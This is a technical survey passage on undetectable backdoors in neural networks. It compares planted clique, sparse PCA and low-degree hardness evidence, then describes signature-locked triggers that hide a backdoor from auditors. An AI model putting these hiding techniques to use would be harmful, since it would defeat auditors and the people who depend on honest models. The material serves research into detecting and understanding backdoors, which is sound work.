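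When the clique size k is between 2 log₂ n and √n, an algorithm with unlimited computation can find the clique, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that can. This range is called a statistical-computational gap. According to the planted clique conjecture, no efficient algorithm exists when k grows more slowly than √n.

### Is a clique of 50 hard to find?

A clique of 50 is too small for the eigenvalue test, but other algorithms may still find it. A message-passing algorithm from 2015 finds cliques above 0.61√n, or 61 people here, and Kunisky and Mao's new algorithm finds those above 0.332√n, or 33 people. Both results are about very large n, so these figures are only a guide for n = 10,000.

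An older trick, which Kunisky and Mao credit to Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, also makes it possible to find a clique of 50. The auditor takes each person in turn and keeps only that person's friends. This removes about half the network, but if the person belongs to the clique, the other 49 members all remain. The ratio of the clique's size to the square root of the network's size then rises from 0.5 to 49/√5,000 = 0.69. That is above 0.61, so the message-passing algorithm can find the remaining members. The auditor needs at most 10,000 runs, one for each person.

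Guessing more members helps because each correct guess halves the network but hardly shrinks the clique. If k is a fixed fraction of √n, a fixed number of guesses is enough and the running time is polynomial, although smaller fractions require higher powers of n. If k grows more slowly than √n, the number of guesses must grow with n, and the running time is no longer polynomial.

Instead of trying every group of k people, the standard shortcut is to check all groups of a size slightly larger than the largest natural clique, as Brennan and Bresler (2019) describe in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*. This takes quasi-polynomial time, n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. With n = 10,000, this means checking about 10⁶⁷ groups of 22 people instead of 10¹³⁵ groups of 50.

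The conjecture therefore describes a trend as n grows and guarantees nothing about a network of any particular size. If k = n^0.4, the clique has about 40 members when n is 10,000, which is 0.4 times √n. When n is a trillion, it has about 63,000 members, which is only 0.06 times √n.

### Why researchers believe in the gap

Besides the long failure to find a better algorithm, the main evidence is that several broad families of algorithms provably fail below √n, including certain random walks, methods that use only averages of the data (statistical queries), a powerful family of optimisation methods called sum-of-squares, and low-degree polynomials. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) extends the limits on sum-of-squares and statistical queries to data with several separate hidden structures. These limits depend on the total planted size, just as the limits for a single clique depend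 on its size k. If backdoors behaved similarly, a planter who added many triggers would have to keep their combined size small to keep them hidden.

A hidden structure does not always create a gap. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) studies networks in which every pair of people has a Gaussian number attached instead of a yes or no. Assuming a hardness conjecture, it finds gaps for hidden cliques and for thick paths and cycles, but none for stars, perfect matchings, spanning trees or ordinary paths. A star consists of all the pairs that include one particular person, so there are only as many stars as people, and an auditor can quickly try them all. Spanning trees have no gap even though a network has vastly more of them than people, so a large number of possible secrets is not enough to make the problem hard.

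### A secret direction in Gaussian data

Sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, is closer to neural networks because its data are real numbers, like weights. The auditor receives t samples, each a list of d numbers. In honest data, all the numbers are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. In planted data, the samples have extra variance θ along a secret direction v, a list of d numbers with total length 1 and only k nonzero entries:

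honest samples: N(0, I_d)

planted samples: N(0, I_d + θvvᵀ)

For example, let d = 4, v = (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and θ = 0.4. The first and third numbers in each sample then each have variance 1.2 instead of 1, and their correlation is about 0.17. The second and fourth numbers are unaffected.

*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) gives the signal strengths that exhaustive search and an efficient test need. The table adds ordinary PCA, a spectral method that ignores sparsity. The table's entries leave out constant factors and use natural logarithms.

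| Method | Needs θ above about | With d = t = 10,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over sets of k coordinates | √(k log d / t) | 0.14 |
| Best known efficient methods for sparse v | √(k² log d / t) | 0.6 |
| Ordinary PCA | √(d / t) | 1 |

The first two rows differ because exhaustive search measures more of the extra variance but also compares more candidates, which makes a large random error more likely. The sample variance along one fixed direction has a random error of around 1/√t, and the largest error among N directions is around √(log N / t). Exhaustive search measures the full extra variance θ, but it compares roughly d^k sets of coordinates, so log N is about k log d. If the auditor instead checks the coordinates one at a time, there are only d candidates. But if v has k equal entries, each of those k coordinates shows only θ/k of extra variance, so θ/k has to exceed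 √(log d / t), which gives the second row.

Ordinary PCA finds the direction with the largest sample variance, sparse or not. With d = t, chance produces a direction with a sample variance of about 4, even though every true variance is 1. PCA can't distinguish a secret direction with θ below 1 from this noise. For k above about 33, ordinary PCA works with a weaker signal than the second row requires, so sparsity no longer helps the efficient auditor.

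Berthet and Rigollet's guarantees include a constant factor of 15 for exhaustive search and 23 for their efficient test, and apply only when θ is at most 1. With d = 10,000, k = 20 and a 5 per cent error rate, the guarantee for the efficient test would require nearly five million samples. The figures 0.14, 0.6 and 1 show how the methods compare as problems grow, but because of these constants they are poor predictions of where each method would start to work on 10,000 samples.

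### Carrying hardness from cliques to directions

Berthet and Rigollet also showed that the gap in sparse PCA is probably real, by reducing planted clique to it. Their reduction is an efficient, partly random translation of networks into samples. A network without a planted clique becomes data with no secret direction, and a network with one becomes data with a secret direction whose nonzero entries correspond to members of the clique. If an efficient test could detect directions well below the level in the second row of the table, an auditor could translate any network, run the test on the result, and detect cliques that, according to the conjecture, no efficient test can detect.

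Wurm's translation of formulas into neural networks only had to preserve the answer. The translation from planted clique to sparse PCA also has to produce the right distribution, because a test for sparse PCA may behave arbitrarily on other data. Total variation distance bounds how much of the test's advantage is lost when the translation is imperfect. If the translated data are within 0.02 of the correct distribution, both with and without a planted clique, a test with an advantage of 0.4 on sparse PCA has an advantage of at least 0.36 on planted clique.

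Berthet and Rigollet note that the quantity computed by exhaustive search is NP-hard even to approximate for arbitrary matrices. This worst-case result is not enough to show that sparse PCA is hard, because the matrices in sparse PCA are random. They cite graph bisection, the problem of dividing a network into equal halves with few links between them, as one that can be hard in the worst case and easy on average.

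Their reduction rules out efficient tests that work for a whole class of noise distributions, but a test designed for exactly Gaussian data might still succeed. This matters for neural networks whose honest weights are exactly Gaussian. Later reductions covered Gaussian data, but mostly proved hardness only for signals weaker than the level at which known algorithms start to fail.

Earlier reductions turned each row of the friendship table into one sample. Brennan and Bresler explain that this destroyed the information in the rows, because a clique is concentrated in k rows and the same k columns, whereas a secret direction affects every sample and so leaves a pattern only in the columns. They instead translate the network into a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. A secret direction affects k rows and k columns of this matrix, just as a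 clique does in the friendship table. They then generate samples that have this covariance matrix.

If the planted clique conjecture holds all the way up to √n, their results match the best known algorithms, apart from logarithmic factors, whenever k grows more slowly than √t and √d. (This version of sparse PCA lets k and θ vary slightly.) For very sparse directions, a weaker conjecture is enough. If someone found an efficient algorithm for all cliques larger than n^0.3, but smaller ones stayed hard, sparse PCA would remain as hard as it now appears for k growing more slowly than t^0.1. This is a severe restriction, because when t is 10,000, t^0.1 is only about 2.5. A planter who wants a trigger with 20 nonzero entries in a network of this size is in practice relying on the full conjecture.

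### Detecting the secret and recovering it

In planted clique, an efficient algorithm for recovering the clique also gives an efficient way to detect whether one was planted. The auditor runs the algorithm and checks whether the people it returns are all friends with each other. A random network of 10,000 people with no planted clique almost never contains a clique of 22 or more, so finding one that large is strong evidence that it was planted.

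Turning a detection algorithm into a recovery algorithm is harder, because a yes-or-no test does not identify the members of the clique. Hirahara and Shimizu nevertheless proved in 2024 that efficient detection would lead to efficient recovery (cited in Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*). Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018) conclude in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* that sparse PCA also has no gap between detection and recovery, assuming the planted clique conjecture.

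In other planted problems the two thresholds differ. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 people form a loose group in which each pair is friends with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. This adds about 20,000 friendships to a total of about 25 million, which has a standard deviation of about 3,500, so counting friendships reveals that a group exists. But each member gains about 20 friends, well within the usual variation of 50, so friend counts barely help identify the members. A backdoor could similarly shift some overall statistic of a model's weights without revealing its trigger.

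### From planted problems to audits

To apply these results to an audit, one has to match up the parts:

| | Planted clique | Sparse PCA | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | coin-toss friendships | Gaussian samples | an honest trainer's weights |
| Secret structure | the k members | the direction v | the trigger |
| Signal strength | k | θ | the backdoor's effect on the network |

Detecting the backdoor in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights, is exactly the sparse PCA problem. The weights leading into each hidden unit are one sample, so a network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units matches the numbers used above. The prescribed training algorithm draws these weights from a bell curve, so the honest distribution is known. The planter gives the weights extra variance along a secret direction and later uses that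 direction as the trigger.

The planter wants a large θ so that the trigger has a strong effect, but θ has to stay below the strength that efficient auditors can detect. Wider networks make this harder because they give the auditor more samples. With a million hidden units instead of 10,000, the efficient threshold in the table falls from 0.6 to 0.06.

Below the threshold, the weights still contain some evidence of a backdoor. With 10,000 inputs and units and θ = 0.4, the sum of the squared weights is on average 0.28 standard deviations higher in backdoored networks than in honest ones. A test based on this sum alone has an advantage of about 0.11. Under the hardness assumption, every efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not necessarily fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) give the same caveat for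 Goldwasser and colleagues' network in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. An auditor who could examine many networks from the same planter might combine these small advantages into a reliable test.

For ordinary trained networks, planted problems are only an analogy. Eggen and colleagues plant a similar secret direction in a trained image classifier, but its weights are not independent and nobody knows the distribution of weights that an honest trainer would produce. Without that distribution there is no precisely stated planted problem to reduce from, and they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable.

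Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by choosing the honest distribution themselves. They add Gaussian noise to a trained model's weights and count the noisy copies as honest. Telling a backdoored copy from these is then at least as hard as sparse PCA. Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce such noisy copies. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a sound detector should accept any model that does its job and has no planted trigger, noisy or not. That is a reasonable requirement for a detector meant to recognise backdoors specifically. But a bank that asked its supplier for ordinary training could reject noisy weights simply because they are noisy, without solving sparse PCA.

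The analogy is even weaker for the capital-city model. Whoever planted the trigger "Quartz ledger:" did not draw the weights from a distribution designed to hide it, and training on poisoned data left traces that Khilar could detect.

### The conjectures at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had proved or refuted the planted clique conjecture or the hardness of sparse PCA. A proof of either would settle P versus NP, which Computational Complexity still listed as open on 3 December.

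This was despite a remarkable year for the field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's AI-generated results as of 7 October, has 40 headings in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about the hardness of approximation. None of the headings is about planted clique or sparse PCA.

Another long-standing hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, has been refuted. It states that solving logical formulas with n variables and three variables per clause takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an algorithm in October that is faster than this for large n. Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that finding a clique of k people in an arbitrary network takes about as long as trying every group. That argument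 no longer works, although its conclusion may still be true. Nobody had derived the planted clique conjecture from the hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't disprove the conjecture, but it does show that a hardness assumption can suddenly be refuted after decades of belief in it.

Kunisky and Mao's algorithm is the most direct recent progress against planted clique. It lowers the multiple of √n at which fast recovery works from 0.61 to 0.332, but it requires multiplying large matrices. One of the OpenAI results speeds up that step by lowering the matrix multiplication exponent from the 2.37 that Kunisky and Mao used to at most 2.25. Neither result reaches cliques that grow more slowly than √n, so neither weakens the conjecture. But planters who chose k as a fixed fraction of √n would have less protection than they had a year earlier.

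Cryptographers have started to rely on a stronger version of the planted clique assumption. Ghosal and colleagues build public-key encryption from planted clique and a second assumption about noisy linear equations. Their scheme requires planted clique to be hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time, up to n^(log^α n) steps for some α between 0 and 1. The assumption cannot be made much stronger, because the quasi-polynomial search already solves planted clique in n^(O(log n)) steps.

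## Low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness

Low-degree polynomials are among the families of algorithms that provably fail below √n. They have become the standard check on a new planted problem because the calculation is often short. A polynomial test adds and multiplies entries of the data to get one number, and flags the data if the number is high. Counting friendships has degree 1 because it only adds entries. Counting triangles (groups of three mutual friends) has degree 3 because it multiplies three entries at a time to check that all three pairs are friends.

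### The low-degree advantage

A polynomial f is a good test if its average on planted data is far from its average on honest data, relative to how much it varies by chance. Suppose we shift f so that its mean on honest data is zero. The low-degree advantage at degree D is the largest value that any such polynomial of degree at most D gives to the ratio

(mean of f on planted data) / √(mean of f² on honest data)

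Unlike the distinguishing advantage of a test, the low-degree advantage can exceed 1. A low-degree advantage of 6 means that some polynomial's mean under the planted distribution is six standard deviations above its mean under the honest distribution, where the standard deviation is also taken under the honest distribution. If the low-degree advantage stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D can have a gap between its two means that grows faster than this standard deviation.

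In planted clique, each pair of friends gets the entry +1 and every other pair gets −1. In honest networks, the product of the entries for any nonempty set of pairs has mean 0 and mean square 1, and the products for different sets are uncorrelated. Every polynomial in the entries is a weighted sum of these products, plus a constant. The best weights are proportional to the products' means in planted networks, and the squared low-degree advantage is the sum of the squares of those means.

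In a planted network, the product for S is always +1 if everyone in S belongs to the clique. If anyone in S does not, a fair coin still decides at least one of the pairs, so the product averages zero. Suppose each person joins the clique independently with probability k/n, which gives it about k members. If S involves v people, its product has mean (k/n)^v. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, evaluate the resulting formula, where the sum covers all non-empty sets of at most D pairs:

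(low-degree advantage)² = Σ (k/n)^(2v)

There are about n²/2 single pairs, and each contributes (k/n)⁴, so together they contribute about k⁴/(2n²). For n = 10,000, this is 0.03 when k = 50 and 40 when k = 300. The square roots, 0.18 and 6.4, are the number of standard deviations by which the clique raises the total number of friendships. The standard deviation of that total is about 3,500, and a clique of 50 adds about 625 friendships, while a clique of 300 adds about 22,500.

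### What larger shapes add

Larger sets of pairs form shapes such as paths and triangles. There are about n^v/v! groups of v people, so all the shapes that involve v people contribute about

(number of shapes / v!) × (k²/n)^v

| People involved | Shapes per group | Contribution, k = 50 | Contribution, k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.01 | 490 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.007 | 11,000 |

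The threshold at √n comes from the factor k²/n. This factor and every row of the table shrink towards zero if k grows more slowly than √n, and grow without limit if k grows faster.

For a fixed n, the number of shapes eventually grows faster than the contribution of each one shrinks. With k = 50, the total contribution rises again to 0.1 for shapes on eight people and 9 for shapes on ten. Most of the shapes on ten people have around 22 pairs, so they matter only to polynomials of high degree. Some polynomial must succeed at a high enough degree, because unlimited computation can detect a clique of 50. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, polynomials of degree up to almost (log n)² provably fail when the clique is smaller than √n. This bound is probably close to the best possible, since the quasi-polynomial search looks for cliques with about (log n)² pairs.

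The same sum explains the constants 0.61 and 0.332 in the best known algorithms for cliques of size λ√n. There are v^(v−2) ways to connect v people into a tree, a connected shape without loops. Dividing by v! leaves a number that grows roughly like e^v, so the trees contribute about (eλ²)^v. This grows with v only if λ is above 1/√e, or 0.61. Kunisky and Mao use a richer family of shapes whose number grows like 9.07^v, which lowers the threshold to 1/√9.07, or 0.332.

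Counting these shapes one by one would take about n^v steps. Kunisky and Mao instead colour the people at random and count only the copies in which everyone has a different colour. For trees and other thin shapes, a computer can build these counts quickly from smaller pieces. Kunisky and Mao also describe polynomials that would detect cliques much smaller than √n. If the planted clique conjecture is true, nobody can compute those polynomials efficiently.

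### From degree to running time

The usual benchmark is a degree of about log n, because polynomials of that degree can approximate many of the best algorithms. Suppose a matrix computed from honest data has 10,000 eigenvalues, all between −1 and 1, while planted data raise one eigenvalue to 1.5. The sum of the 24th powers of the eigenvalues is at most 10,000 for honest data and at least 1.5²⁴, or about 16,800, for planted data. This sum is a polynomial of degree 24 in the matrix entries, and the power required to separate the two cases grows only in proportion to log n.

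In a 2018 PhD thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned this pattern into the low-degree conjecture. It states that if the low-degree advantage stays bounded at a degree slightly above log n, such as (log n)^1.1, no polynomial-time test can distinguish planted from honest data with an error rate that shrinks to zero. The conjecture has three conditions:

- The entries of the honest data are independent.
- Relabelling the people does not change the planted distribution.
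- The planted data include noise, meaning that fresh random values replace a small constant fraction of the entries.

Under a broader version of the conjecture, if degree-D polynomials fail, any successful test needs about n^D steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

*Computational Complexity of Statistics* lists dozens of planted problems in which low-degree polynomials stop working at about the same point as the best known algorithms. One is sparse PCA, where each sample has d entries and the secret direction has k nonzero entries. If the number of samples is proportional to d and the extra variance θ is a constant below the level that ordinary PCA needs, polynomials fail at every degree that grows more slowly than k²/d. The best known algorithms take time exponential in about k²/d. For d = 10,000, k²/d is 4 when k = 200 and 100 when k = 1,000.

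### What a bounded advantage leaves open

The low-degree advantage compares only means and standard deviations. Even if every polynomial of degree D has the same mean on both kinds of data, its values may differ in other ways, such as how often they are very large. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves that such differences cannot help a test when the data are a list of bits whose order carries no information. In that case, if the low-degree advantage vanishes at a degree proportional to log n, no test can tell the two kinds of data apart once noise is added, however long it runs. For matrices of Gaussian numbers, the paper proves only that counts of any one constant-sized shape fail. Ruling out eigenvalue methods would require the same result for shapes of size about log n.

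A large low-degree advantage does not prove that detection is easy, or even possible. A rare event in the planted data can raise a polynomial's mean even when most planted data still looks like honest data.

A bounded advantage also allows tests that do slightly better than chance. In planted clique, counting friendships has a distinguishing advantage of about k²/(2√π n), or 0.07 for k = 50 and n = 10,000. Nagda and Raghavendra prove that, under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient test does noticeably better when n is large and k is at most n^(1/2−α) for some constant α > 0. (For n = 10,000 itself, guessing members and searching among their friends may do much better.)

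An advantage of this size is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Nagda and Raghavendra also show how to hide a clique better, again assuming the conjecture. They slightly reweight the planted networks so that low-degree averages nearly match those of honest networks, then add some randomness. This brings every efficient test's advantage below 1/n^c, for any constant c chosen in advance. It is unclear whether a planter could do the same with a neural network's weights.

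### Recovery can be hard when detection is easy

*Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (Schramm and Wein, 2020) adapts the method to recovery. It studies how accurately a polynomial can estimate one piece of the secret, such as whether a particular person belongs to the clique (1 for yes, 0 for no). Always answering k/n, the fraction of people in the clique, gives a mean squared error of (k/n)(1 − k/n), or about 0.005 for 50 members among 10,000 people. Recovery is hard for low-degree polynomials if none of them achieves a noticeably lower error than this constant answer. For a backdoor, the corresponding question is whether a particular input entry belongs to the trigger.

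In planted clique, detection and recovery become hard at the same point, √n. Schramm and Wein show that detection can be easier than recovery in another problem, where an n × n matrix contains Gaussian noise and the entries for pairs within a hidden group of ρn people are raised by λ. This raises the sum of all entries by λρ²n², while the sum's standard deviation is roughly n, so the sum is a degree-1 test that detects the group when λρ²n is large. But low-degree polynomials can recover the group only when λρ√n is large. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.02, the first expression is 8 and the second is 0.4. These values match the earlier example of 2,000 people who are friends with probability 0.51.

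As *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) restates the theorem, when λρ√n shrinks like a fixed negative power of n, even polynomials of degree n^ε, far above log n, fail for some small constant ε > 0. Failure here means a large mean squared error, which does not strictly rule out recovery, because someone might still find the members by checking which estimates exceed a cutoff.

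### Algorithms that exploit exact data

Low-degree polynomials fail on some problems that simple algorithms solve. Suppose an auditor receives 100,000 equations about n = 10,000 unknown bits. Each equation gives the parity (odd or even) of the sum of three randomly chosen bits. Either a hidden assignment satisfies all of the equations, or coin tosses decided the parities. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly distinguishes the two cases. Low-degree polynomials fail unless there are around n^1.5 equations, which is a million here. They rely on small groups of equations in which every bit appears an even number of times, so that the bits cancel and only the parities remain. With 100,000 equations, nearly all such groups are large.

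Gaussian elimination fails if a few of the parities are wrong, because it adds many equations together. If 1 per cent are wrong, a sum of 300 parities is correct only 50.1 per cent of the time.

Another example, from Zadik and colleagues (2022), is the search for a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree methods work only when d is well below √n, which is 100 for n = 10,000. Lattice reduction, a technique for finding short vectors in a grid of points, works for every d up to n − 1, or 9,999 in this case, but it tolerates very little noise.

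Defenders of the low-degree method reply that such algorithms are brittle and that realistic data are noisy, which is why Hopkins's conjecture requires noise. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* argues that the low-degree threshold for parity equations may be more meaningful than the true threshold, because it appears to mark where the problem becomes solvable despite errors.

This defence relies on a noise condition that planted clique does not meet either, as *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem* (2024) points out. A clique of 50 vertices has 1,225 pairs, so flipping 1 per cent of all pairs at random leaves the clique complete with a probability of less than one in 200,000. The low-degree evidence that planted clique is hard therefore relies on applying the conjecture's intuition outside its formal conditions.

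### Counterexamples that tolerate noise

More serious counterexamples use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can repair errors. With a suitable code, any small set of positions in a random codeword looks like coin tosses, so the low-degree advantage is zero. But a decoder can recognise a slightly corrupted codeword, because a truly random string is almost never close to one. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) uses such a code to show that the conjecture needs its symmetry condition. The decoder relies on the order of the positions, so the example fails if they are shuffled.

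Holmgren and Wein also refuted the original conjecture for real-valued data. The noise in Hopkins's conjecture replaced a few entries and left the rest exact, and a single exact real number can store a long message. Holmgren and Wein suggested adding a little noise to every entry instead, and argued that their examples clarified where the method applies without undermining it.

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, built a code whose decoder can handle both noise and shuffling. The low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree close to n, so under the broader conjecture, detection should take nearly exponential time. Their test takes only about n^(log n) steps, which refutes the broader conjecture but not the original claim about polynomial time.

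*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproves the original claim. It constructs planted networks that satisfy all three conditions, and a test that runs in time proportional to the size of the data. In these networks, each person has a short hidden string of bits, which a fixed formula expands into a longer list. A random rule decides from two people's lists whether they are friends. Mao chooses the lists so that any set of friendships up to a certain size is exactly as random as coin tosses. That size grows like (log n)², or a higher power of log n if desired, so every polynomial up to that degree has zero advantage.

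The test picks a number of "anchor" people proportional to log n. For each of √n other people, it records which anchors are their friends, then extends the record with products of its entries. It then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the extended records add up to zero. This almost always happens in planted networks and almost never in honest ones. In a planted network, each record depends on one short hidden string through simple formulas, so fewer than √n of the extended records can be linearly independent.

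The test tolerates noise because noise leaves many records unchanged. With 50 anchors and a noise rate of 1 per cent, about 60 per cent of the records stay intact. Mao proves that, below some constant noise rate, the intact records are enough for the test to work when n is large. Mao reached the final construction through several rounds of discussion with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Counterexample | Survives noise | Symmetric | Honest entries independent | Running time of the test |
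|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and Wein, binary code | yes | no | yes | polynomial |
| Buhai and colleagues, shuffled code | yes | yes | yes | about n^(log n) |
| Buhai and colleagues, largest eigenvalue | yes | yes | no | polynomial |
| Mao, hidden bit strings | yes | yes | yes | polynomial |

In the largest-eigenvalue example, Buhai and colleagues choose the eigenvalues of random matrices so that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish planted matrices from unplanted ones, although the largest eigenvalue can. Polynomials can imitate eigenvalue methods in the way described above only when there is a clear gap between the largest eigenvalue and the rest.

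Some recent counterexamples look less contrived. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies a special case of the standard problem of finding a subspace that contains unusually many of the data points. Low-degree polynomials fail even at degree n^c for some constant c > 0, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm works and tolerates noise. It uses the fact that ordinary data points rarely cluster near a subspace. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives parity equations with random errors that a polynomial-time algorithm can handle, although low-degree predictions suggest exponential time. Their special structure violates the symmetry condition.

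### What remains of the method

Defenders of the low-degree conjecture can no longer rely on noise and symmetry as formal conditions. They can still argue that low-degree predictions are accurate for natural problems, and the method's many successes support them. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that efficient tests can still detect after noise, but leaves open how to state this condition. Researchers continue to use the method as a heuristic. For example, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) mentions the 2025 refutation and still treats low-degree bounds as evidence of hardness.

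Treating the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness seems reasonable for planted clique and sparse PCA, where proofs against other families of algorithms and decades of failed attempts support the same conclusion. It is riskier for a new backdoor, because the planter designs the distribution. If the design contains algebraic structure, a test like Mao's might detect the backdoor even though every low-degree polynomial fails.

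### Applying the method to network weights

The low-degree evidence applies to Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU network with random weights, where detecting the backdoor is a sparse PCA problem. It predicts that detection is hard in the range where known algorithms fail. But Hopkins's conjecture does not cover the symmetry of a weight matrix, whose hidden units and inputs can be relabelled separately. When Buhai and colleagues adapted their shuffled code to rectangular data with this symmetry, their test ran in polynomial time, so the general rule had already failed for such data a year before Mao's result. No similar test is known for sparse PCA.

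The random layers of Bogdanov and colleagues also have Gaussian honest weights. They leave open whether any efficient test can detect stronger versions of their backdoor, which are statistically detectable. One could try the low-degree calculation on these versions, but a bounded advantage would be weak evidence of hardness, because the trigger is an integer vector whose product with the weights is nearly zero, and it resembles the hidden vectors that lattice reduction can find.

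Nobody appears to have published a low-degree calculation for the weights of a trained network with a backdoor. The low-degree evidence applies to backdoors only through sparse PCA and similar problems. It applies to Choudhary and colleagues' noisy models, for example, because of their link to sparse PCA.

The main obstacle for trained networks is again that nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights. The calculation above was short because honest friendships are independent coin tosses, which made the products uncorrelated. For trained weights, we cannot compute a polynomial's mean or standard deviation under the honest distribution, so the low-degree advantage has no definite value.

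Auditors who run a spectral test face the same obstacle. Random matrix theory predicts an upper limit for the eigenvalues of purely random weights, and a planted direction may show up as an eigenvalue above that limit. Eggen and colleagues point out that trained networks already have such eigenvalues, because training creates strong directions for the features it learns. They conclude that there is no general way to tell whether a large eigenvalue comes from a learned feature or a planted direction. This helps a planter who hides a direction among the learned ones, but it does not prove that every efficient test would miss the planted direction.

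## Triggers locked by signatures, hashes and program obfuscation

Hiding a trigger in the statistics of a network's weights relies on a conjecture about one particular random problem. If the planter writes part of the network directly, they can instead use ordinary cryptography, by adding a check that only the holder of a secret key can pass. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with digital signatures, and their construction works for any classifier.

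### What a signature guarantees

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, the second uses the signing key to sign a message, and the third uses the verification key to accept or reject a message and its signature. The scheme is secure if an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages it chooses.

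Leslie Lamport showed in 1979 how to build signatures from a one-way function f. Before signing a single bit, the signer picks two random numbers, a₀ and a₁, and publishes f(a₀) and f(a₁). To sign a 0, the signer reveals a₀, and anyone can apply f to it and compare the result with the published value. Forging a signature on a 1 would require finding an input that f maps to f(a₁), which is infeasible. A 256-bit message needs 512 random numbers, and the signer can use them for only one message.

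Later schemes removed that limit, and John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction therefore requires only that one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption for all of cryptography.

### A classifier with a signature check

The construction divides each input into three parts: the main contents w, one bit y for the answer that the planter wants, and a space σ for a signature. The backdoored model gives

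- the answer y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y);
- the original classifier's answer, otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the planter sets y to "approve", signs w and y together, and puts the signature in σ. With 512-bit signatures, this changes at most 513 bits of the application. Such a trigger fits easily in a photograph but not in a form with a few short fields.

The clean and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature. Any black-box test's advantage in telling them apart is therefore at most the probability that one of its queries contains a forgery. Designers of signature schemes often aim for forgery to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second.

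Gradients don't help find the trigger either. In most natural versions of the check, the output is the same for every input without a valid signature, so small changes to such an input don't affect the output. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for the same reason, further training by gradient descent leaves the check intact.

This guarantee covers only inputs on which the two models differ. If a small change to the income field fools the original classifier, it also fools the backdoored one, and an auditor may well find it. Finding a working trigger is infeasible only if the original classifier has no such weaknesses. If the bank prescribed a training method that prevented them, the planter could still deliver a model in which every application has a trigger, and no efficient auditor could find one.

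### Why triggered inputs do not help to make new ones

Goldwasser and colleagues' simpler backdoor, which checks whether the parity of each group of numbers matches a secret bit, is easy to copy. Anyone who knows the groups can read every secret bit from one altered application. In the signature construction, an altered application contains a signature that is valid only for that application, so a customer who changes the name on it makes the signature invalid.

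Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two forgers who each try to produce a new pair of inputs, consisting of an input and a slightly changed version that gets a different answer. The unaided forger has only the model. The aided forger can also ask the planter to alter as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient aided forger, some efficient unaided forger does nearly as well:

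Pr[the aided forger succeeds] − Pr[the unaided forger succeeds] ≤ a negligible amount

The changed version must not be one the planter supplied. Otherwise, the aided forger could take an altered application from the planter, pair it with a slightly different original and present the pair as new. The definition compares two forgers because many classifiers have natural weaknesses that anyone can exploit without the planter's help.

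The proof shows how an unaided forger can imitate an aided one. The unaided forger generates a fresh pair of keys and replaces the planter's verification key in the model with their own. They can now sign anything, so they can answer all of the aided forger's requests as the planter would. Eventually the aided forger's method produces a new pair of original and changed inputs. The changed input cannot contain a valid signature, because the method would then have forged one. The pair must therefore exploit a weakness of the original classifier, so it also works on the planter's model.

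How widely a signature can be reused depends on how much of the input the planter signs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the theorem for a version in which the signed message can be a specific feature of the input. If the planter signed only an applicant's postcode, for example, customers could copy the signature to any other application with the same postcode.

### What an auditor with the weights sees

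The backdoored network contains the checking circuit and the verification key, which Eggen and colleagues describe as easy to discover by inspecting the weights. It does not contain the signing key, so the auditor can detect the backdoor but cannot produce a trigger, as with the stored hash. For the planter, the signature has the added benefit that an intercepted trigger does not reveal the signing key, whereas one intercepted trigger for a stored hash reveals a password that anyone can reuse.

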